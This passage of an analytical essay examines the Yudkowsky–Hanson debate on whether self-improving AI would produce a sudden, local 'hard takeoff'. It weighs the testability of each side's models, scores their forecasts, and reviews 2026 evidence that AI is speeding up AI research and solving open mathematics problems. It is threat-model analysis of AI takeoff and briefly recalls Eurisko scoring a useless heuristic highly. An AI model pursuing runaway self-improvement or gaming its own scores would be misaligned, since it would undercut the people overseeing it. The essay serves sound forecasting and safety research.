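In November Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Observing Optimization* (chapter 13). He called Hanson's attempt "virtuous" but thought growth rates measured the wrong thing. A new breed of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy can replace the old breed, but the number of wolves may fall if the supply of prey is fixed. Better weapons may likewise leave a human population no larger. He wanted to measure how fast a process finds better designs, for example by how quickly a new adaptation replaces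 an old one.

The wolf example correctly shows that counting bodies or output can miss real improvement, but Yudkowsky then needs some other measurement. Hanson wrote that if history could not test the theory, some other data had to, or he could not see how Yudkowsky could have much confidence in it. Yudkowsky replied that the evidence a theory needs depends on what it is used to predict. Predicting the doubling time of the next growth curve requires a close fit to data. He thought it took much less to judge whether a self-improving AI would happen to land in the narrow range that gives a smooth takeoff. But one has to know the curves fairly well to know that the range is narrow.

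In his next post, Yudkowsky guessed that evolution speeds up with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit, and noted that this could be tested in a laboratory. He also denied ever holding that only changes to the innovating process matter, since an ordinary innovation can be huge if it opens up enough others. This is reasonable, but it rescues the theory from Hanson's historical test by letting it fit almost any pattern of past speed-ups. The later description of the theory as "untestable" is closest to fair on this point, but it still goes too far, because Yudkowsky went on to list some future outcomes that would count against him.

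### One history, many theories

Yudkowsky's most general reply to the demand for vetting is *Underconstrained Abstractions* (chapter 38), from 4 December. He argued that a theory can pass a test against history without history giving much reason to prefer it, because the same facts fit other theories equally well. Moore's law, for instance, has at least three readings:

- Computing power grows exponentially with time.
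- Investment in chips grows even faster, and each extra dollar buys less.
- Computing power depends on how much thinking researchers do, and they have always thought at the same speed.

All of these readings match the record. Their predictions differ only if something changes, for example if the researchers start to think a hundred times faster. The third reading then implies a great acceleration, while the first implies none.

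He made the same complaint about growth economics, which he had begun to read. One well-known model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Taking *N* ideas three at a time gives *N*! / (3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations, so 100 ideas give 161,700 and 1,000 give about 166 million. But the model uses only the fact that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that feature would fit the data equally well, so the fit is not evidence that ideas arise by combination.

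Hanson asked whether it was supposed to follow that the whole field was useless, or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. He pointed out that Yudkowsky kept writing "verify", a very high standard, when Hanson had asked only that people "vet and validate". He also thought Yudkowsky's own evidence fell well short. Yudkowsky had inferred that evolution had not run into diminishing returns from the fact that the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Hanson did not think a factor of four could show that.

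I think both of them are right here, and the result favours neither. Economists have tested their models only on human economies, so we can't use those tests to settle what happens when the workers' minds change. But this gap in the evidence doesn't support Yudkowsky's alternative either. As Hanson wrote in the comments to *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (chapter 39), being able to find models with an explosion in them "says little about if it will actually happen". Similarly, new companies usually have a coherent story about why their sales will soar, whether or not they do.

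### Two growth models and a double standard

Yudkowsky then asked which tested abstractions could be used to work out whether Moore's law would have gone differently after 1970 if computers had been able to run a human-level researcher that year. Hanson pointed to his unpublished 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which he called early and crude. It uses the standard idea of learning by doing, in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky read it, objected that its machine workers became cheaper and more numerous but never faster, and asked, "How many new assumptions, exactly, are fatal?"

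His rival model, which he had illustrated with chip engineers running on their own chips, is short enough to give in full. If computer speed *s* grows exponentially with time, then in suitable units *s* = *e*^*t*. Yudkowsky supposes that progress really depends on *y*, the time the researchers themselves experience, so that *s* = *e*^*y*. Researchers who run on these computers experience time at the rate *s*, which gives

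d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, and therefore *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

The constant *C* depends on the starting point, and *y* grows without limit as *t* approaches *C*. If speed doubles every 18 months of the researchers' own time, this happens after 18/ln 2, or about 26, months. Yudkowsky's simpler version took three years because its researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling. He meant the formula to apply only for as long as Moore's law would otherwise have stayed exponential.

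In *True Sources of Disagreement* (chapter 47), Yudkowsky compared his model with Hanson's. He argued that both were of a kind nobody had used before, dealt with a world nobody had seen, and reached conclusions most economists would probably reject. He thought a contest over which was better vetted would "at best be even", and might favour his own because it was simpler. He suspected that Hanson really objected to his conclusions or premises for other reasons, and was holding them to a stricter standard. He also found the charge that his ideas were "unvetted" hard to answer, because his whole argument was about redesigning minds, and if the charge applied to every such possibility he had little left to talk about.

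Hanson replied that most readers of the blog were in no position to judge, but that specialists, who had spent decades testing models of how whole economies grow, could tell which model was better built. He also objected that a model in which only the workers' speed matters "misses an awful lot", because companies such as Intel trade off how much work they get from each employee against pay and experience. In an earlier exchange he had conceded that a model could reasonably treat having faster researchers differently from having more of them.

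Yudkowsky called this an appeal to authority. He wrote that the specialists' experience was entirely with humans, and he wanted to know which pieces of a model they considered vetted and on what evidence. Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who worked on intelligence and growth, as a referee. The printed comments include no verdict from Jones on either model.

The charge of a double standard is partly right. Economists had tested the parts of Hanson's model, such as learning by doing, but nobody had tested what happens when machine workers are added to it, so "vetted" describes the parts better than the forecast. But Yudkowsky's model has less support. It assumes that research speeds up in proportion to thinking speed, and the history of Moore's law cannot support this over the alternatives, as Yudkowsky himself had argued the day before he set out the model. Human researchers have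 always thought at one speed, so the history cannot separate the effect of their thinking time from that of clock time. Hanson's specific objections are stronger than his appeal to specialists, because readers can check them for themselves.

Yudkowsky also offered a substitute for vetting, which he called an antiprediction. Someone who says "you won't win the lottery" is only declining to bet on one ticket out of millions, though it may sound like a bold claim. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (chapter 49), he applied this to the speed of a takeoff. A computer chip running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He argued that this is a narrow window on a scale from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe. It covers about four of the scale's roughly 61 factors of ten. He concluded that an AI that takes off at all will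 probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.

He called this version "pretty naive", and it is. The same reasoning would make it unlikely that a cathedral takes between a week and a century to build. We can reject that conclusion because we know something about stone and masons. An AI that had to wait for experiments, factories or people would be tied to some of the same timescales. Estimating how much it would have to wait requires the kind of detailed knowledge that the antiprediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

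### Later versions of the objection

By 2012 Yudkowsky was complaining of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. He wrote that for Hanson "the one true analogy" was to farming and industry. In *Foom Debate, Again* (chapter 60), from February 2013, Hanson denied claiming that one analogy was true and the rest false, and explained what he had meant by "unvetted". He preferred categories that a large community had found useful on related problems. He thought that until people saw an AI substantially improve itself, those categories should shape ideas about AI more than the other way round.

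Hanson now granted "fully" that machines able to redesign their own minds would be a new factor in the world. But he wrote that many dozens of factors had come and gone over a few million years, and overall growth had greatly and lastingly sped up only three times. If "many dozens" means sixty, the base rate is one in twenty, which is low but not tiny. A hard takeoff would also have to be local, which makes it less likely, but Hanson needs separate evidence to show how much less.

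In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson wrote that his main criticism of AI risk discussions was that their abstractions needed more vetting. He thought educated people trust abstractions too much because handling them well brings status. He said academics at least challenge new abstractions before accepting them, but informal communities of clever people often do not. He counted the "rationalists" as one such community, though also as one of those he had most enjoyed.

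Hanson's post is more practical than his side of the 2008 exchange. He suggested collecting examples and checking whether a claim holds for each. Where two abstractions apply to the same case, one can use both and see whether they agree. None of this requires a community of specialists, so a supporter of Yudkowsky could start at once. Hanson also recommended listening to "aged polymaths" like himself who know the tests of many fields. A reader replied that such people had run medicine before the twentieth century and physics before the seventeenth, and had got almost everything wrong until they had experiments and proofs to check their ideas against.

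## What would count as evidence, and what has happened since 2008

Experiments and proofs can check an idea only if it is definite enough to fail. The case for a hard takeoff combines three claims that differ a great deal in this respect:

- Some method that nobody foresaw will turn up. Yudkowsky put no date on this, so almost nothing could refute it. After a quiet decade one can still say that the method is on its way.
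- A mind smarter than its observers will reach its goal by means they cannot name. This is the claim behind the comparison with Kasparov. One can test it wherever the observers know the goal and can tell whether the mind has reached it.
- Progress will jump, and in one place. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree mainly about this, and one can test it by looking at trends and at the gaps between competitors.

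Evidence for the first two claims does little to support the third. To update the odds between two views, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each view. Suppose someone thinks Yudkowsky and Hanson are equally likely to be right, and researchers then discover a startling new way to train AI. If the discovery had a probability of 0.9 under both views (an invented number), the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

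Suppose AIs become as good at AI research as people, and for the next five years progress stays smooth and several companies stay close together. If those five years had a probability of 0.1 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.6 on Hanson's, they would shift the odds sixfold towards Hanson. Someone who began at even odds would then favour Hanson by 6 to 1, while someone who began at 9 to 1 for Yudkowsky would still favour him, but only by 3 to 2. If the five years went differently, the corresponding probabilities would be 0.9 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.4 on Hanson's, and the odds would shift 2.25-fold towards Yudkowsky.

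### The outcomes Yudkowsky ruled out

Yudkowsky, in *Hard Takeoff* (chapter 35), wrote on 2 December 2008 that bottlenecks, lucky finds and sudden insights would defeat any attempt to calculate the path of a takeoff. He would therefore stick to qualitative predictions. The next day, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (chapter 37), he listed two things that "shouldn't happen" if he was right, and a third that he did not think his analysis allowed:

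1. An AI that modifies itself, built without much insight, climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops.
2. Programmers push an AI that mostly does not modify itself to human level, then to that of a very smart human, then a little beyond. It never comes to understand its own workings and just keeps improving smoothly.
3. Many specialised AIs, each better than people only in its own field, trade knowledge and skills. They improve together with the economy around them, along a curve like compound interest.

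The third was his summary of Hanson's view, and he warned that he might have got it wrong. He also described a milder version of the second, in which the AI cannot handle changing itself, so researchers push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree".

This list is a good answer to the charge that his theory is untestable. But it has no time limits, so it is unclear how long an AI would have to stay at a very smart human's level to count as having stopped.

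Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI's growth would jump once it could do AI theory. He later guessed in *Hard Takeoff* that this would happen at around human level.

Yudkowsky had two reasons for rejecting the economy of specialists. Human abilities draw on shared machinery, so he thought an AI that could replace a human biologist and do nothing else was about as likely as an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. He also thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even two copies of one program, shown the same apple, would build on what they saw differently and end up with thoughts "written in a different language". A self-improving AI's gains would therefore stay with that AI.

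### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, is the most careful attempt to compare the two men's forecasts with events. The reviewer searched the book of their debate for predictions that could already be judged. For each, the reviewer asked whether the following fifteen years would have surprised a believer in Yudkowsky's view more than a believer in Hanson's. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge.

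| Question | Better forecast | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) | Cyc still had customers |
| Will AI come before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky (yes) | Both men were very unsure of the dates |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson (yes) | Developers mostly train new language models from scratch |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Hanson (yes) | True of designs, less so of what a trained network knows |
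| Are algorithms much more important than computing power? | Hanson (no) | Researchers' thinking time may have been the real limit |

The reviewer left other questions open, including whether AI needs the knowledge people have built up. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in 2017 without studying human games. Hanson replied that it was a narrow tool and that he had always expected such tools to improve quickly. Language models, which are far more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, and that relying on abstractions with a record of successful predictions "looks like a pretty good policy".

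Commenters objected most to the verdict on sharing knowledge. Several wrote that two language models cannot simply exchange what they know, and that averaging their internal numbers works only if the models began their training together. Others replied that developers can train one model on another's answers, or connect a vision model to a language model with fairly little compute.

A local takeoff depends more on whether competitors can catch up, and to do that they need only a good design and the means to train it. Hanson expected the many AI designs of 2008 to converge, as designs for other new technologies have. They have largely converged on a design called the transformer, so an improvement to one system often helps with others. His conclusion therefore still holds on this point despite the objections, at least while companies publish their designs or fail to keep them secret.

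Yudkowsky's view of computing power has aged less well. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. One commenter noted that between 2012 and 2020 better algorithms made training on a standard image task about 44 times more efficient, while the computing power used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold. But Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research.

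A machine doing a hundred billion operations a second, roughly the speed of a good desktop in 2008, would need about 32 million years to do 10²⁶ operations. Yudkowsky's guess was about running a finished mind rather than training one, so this does not refute him, though it makes it hard to imagine someone training such a mind in a basement.

Some commenters thought it was too early to score anything. The reviewer had also chosen side predictions because the main ones were not yet due. Cyc's failure is weak evidence about takeoffs, so counting wins is less useful than looking at the answers on sharing and computing power.

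### What the two men said later

Yudkowsky thinks events went further in his direction than he had argued. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, he wrote that reality had landed on the "further Eliezer side of Eliezer". He was surprised that such simple designs could handle many kinds of task, and that they improved so fast with more computing power.

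In the same message he conceded that he could now imagine people scaling a system past human level without recursive self-improvement, which he had told Hanson would be needed for fast gains. AI might then stay at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before a takeoff. He still believed that an AI well past humans in every respect would tend to take off, because it could see many possible improvements to its own code.

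He explained the mistake that month in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. By their account, he had concentrated on self-improvement, his strongest argument against Hanson, and missed a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong, which was that people could throw thousands of chips at a problem and get results. He thought that other things were also true and had happened first, not that his argument had been false. Ngo answered that the argument had depended on an unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this. A few minutes later he still called the original argument "unfalsified", since it was about what happens once an AI is smart enough.

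Ngo's point seems right, and it limits how much credit Yudkowsky can take. Systems became general sooner than Hanson's arguments suggested, but by a route Yudkowsky had not predicted, which took enormous amounts of hardware and was open to any company that could pay for it. This supports Yudkowsky on how far and how fast AI could improve, but it also supports Hanson's doubt that one project would do it alone.

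In the same 2021 chat, Yudkowsky recalled his 2008 forecast that a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Sceptics had asked how he knew the problem was solvable. He reasoned that evolution could not have produced useful proteins unless folding followed regular patterns, which a clever enough mind could exploit. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later solved the problem, though it was far from superintelligent. The forecast was a fair success at naming a goal without naming the method, but the result also shows that such a feat does not require a superintelligence.

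Hanson has changed his position less. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's 2023 reply, quotes a summary Hanson had just written. He still expected the world economy to go through a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months. Because that window spans centuries, his forecast is nearly as hard to refute as a prediction of a surprise with no date.

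Hanson's reason for doubting a local takeoff is easier to examine. He argues that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve almost everything and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, so a technology with all three features must be rarer still. If each feature had a one in ten chance and the three were independent, the combined chance would be one in a thousand. But they may not be independent, because a company whose AI had begun to speed up its research would have a broadly useful technology, a chance of large advances and a strong reason to keep it secret.

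### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now helps to build AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* compares this with 1% five months earlier. Any conclusion about the 2008 debate drawn from the 2026 figures on AI research is an inference, because nobody collected them to settle it.

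If Claude does 26% of the work, the same staff can get through about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74), assuming that people do the other 74% at their old pace and that supervising Claude takes no time. The work left to people limits the gain. Yudkowsky made much the same argument about Engelbart's tools, which left the hardest part of the work to the brain. But the gain could grow quickly, because the same calculation gives a tenfold increase when AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold increase at 99%.

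The evaluation group METR looked directly for the speed-up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Fermi could measure *k* for his pile as he built it, but nobody can yet do this for AI with any confidence, even from inside a company.

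The most striking public figures are for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If Yudkowsky's theory is right, we would expect an acceleration like this once AI could do AI research.

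gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary research and unused computing power would then have arrived all at once. The next few years should help show which explanation is right. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone, but if self-improvement is the cause, it should stay fast or get faster.

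Another doubt concerns a different measure, an index that combines many benchmarks. In a comment under *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist says that OpenAI's progress on this index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for the second speed-up, but in 2024 such agents were too weak to explain the first. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which Anthropic took up on a large scale later than OpenAI. Reinforcement learning cannot directly explain OpenAI's loss figures because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on it.

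If nostalgebraist is right, a second company got the same speed-up about a year after the first, and Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI. That looks more like Hanson's picture of shared progress than like a single project pulling away.

Of the outcomes Yudkowsky listed in 2008, events so far most resemble the one he called unlikely, in which researchers improve systems that do not rewrite themselves. By his own standard, this counts against him to some degree. He ruled out a smooth rise past the level of very smart humans, but that prediction is still untested. AI can now solve mathematical problems that no one had managed to solve, but people still led most of the research at Anthropic in August 2026.

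### Methods nobody foresaw

Mathematics is a good place to test whether a smarter mind will reach its goal by means people cannot name, because everyone knows what the problem is and people or computers can check the proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them.

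In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. It classed 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which take less insight to find than general proofs. djbinder found a similar share of counterexamples among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the share among human results.

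The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the OpenAI papers contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to absorb, and that they could do all sorts of new things once they had (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). This fits Yudkowsky's claim about goals and methods well. It is weaker evidence of magic in his sense, which requires a method that people *could not* have foreseen, because these may only be methods that nobody had found yet.

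One of the results also shows that a surprising method need not be powerful. It is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that is faster in principle than the standard method, but by so little that Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon.

AI may have done so well in mathematics partly because ideas there are easy to test. A proof either works or fails, and a computer can often check it. Eurisko had no such test, so a useless heuristic could earn a high score. Improving a modern AI falls between these two cases. Researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better, but each trial takes time and computing power, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Success in mathematics is therefore only a partial guide to how well an AI would improve itself.
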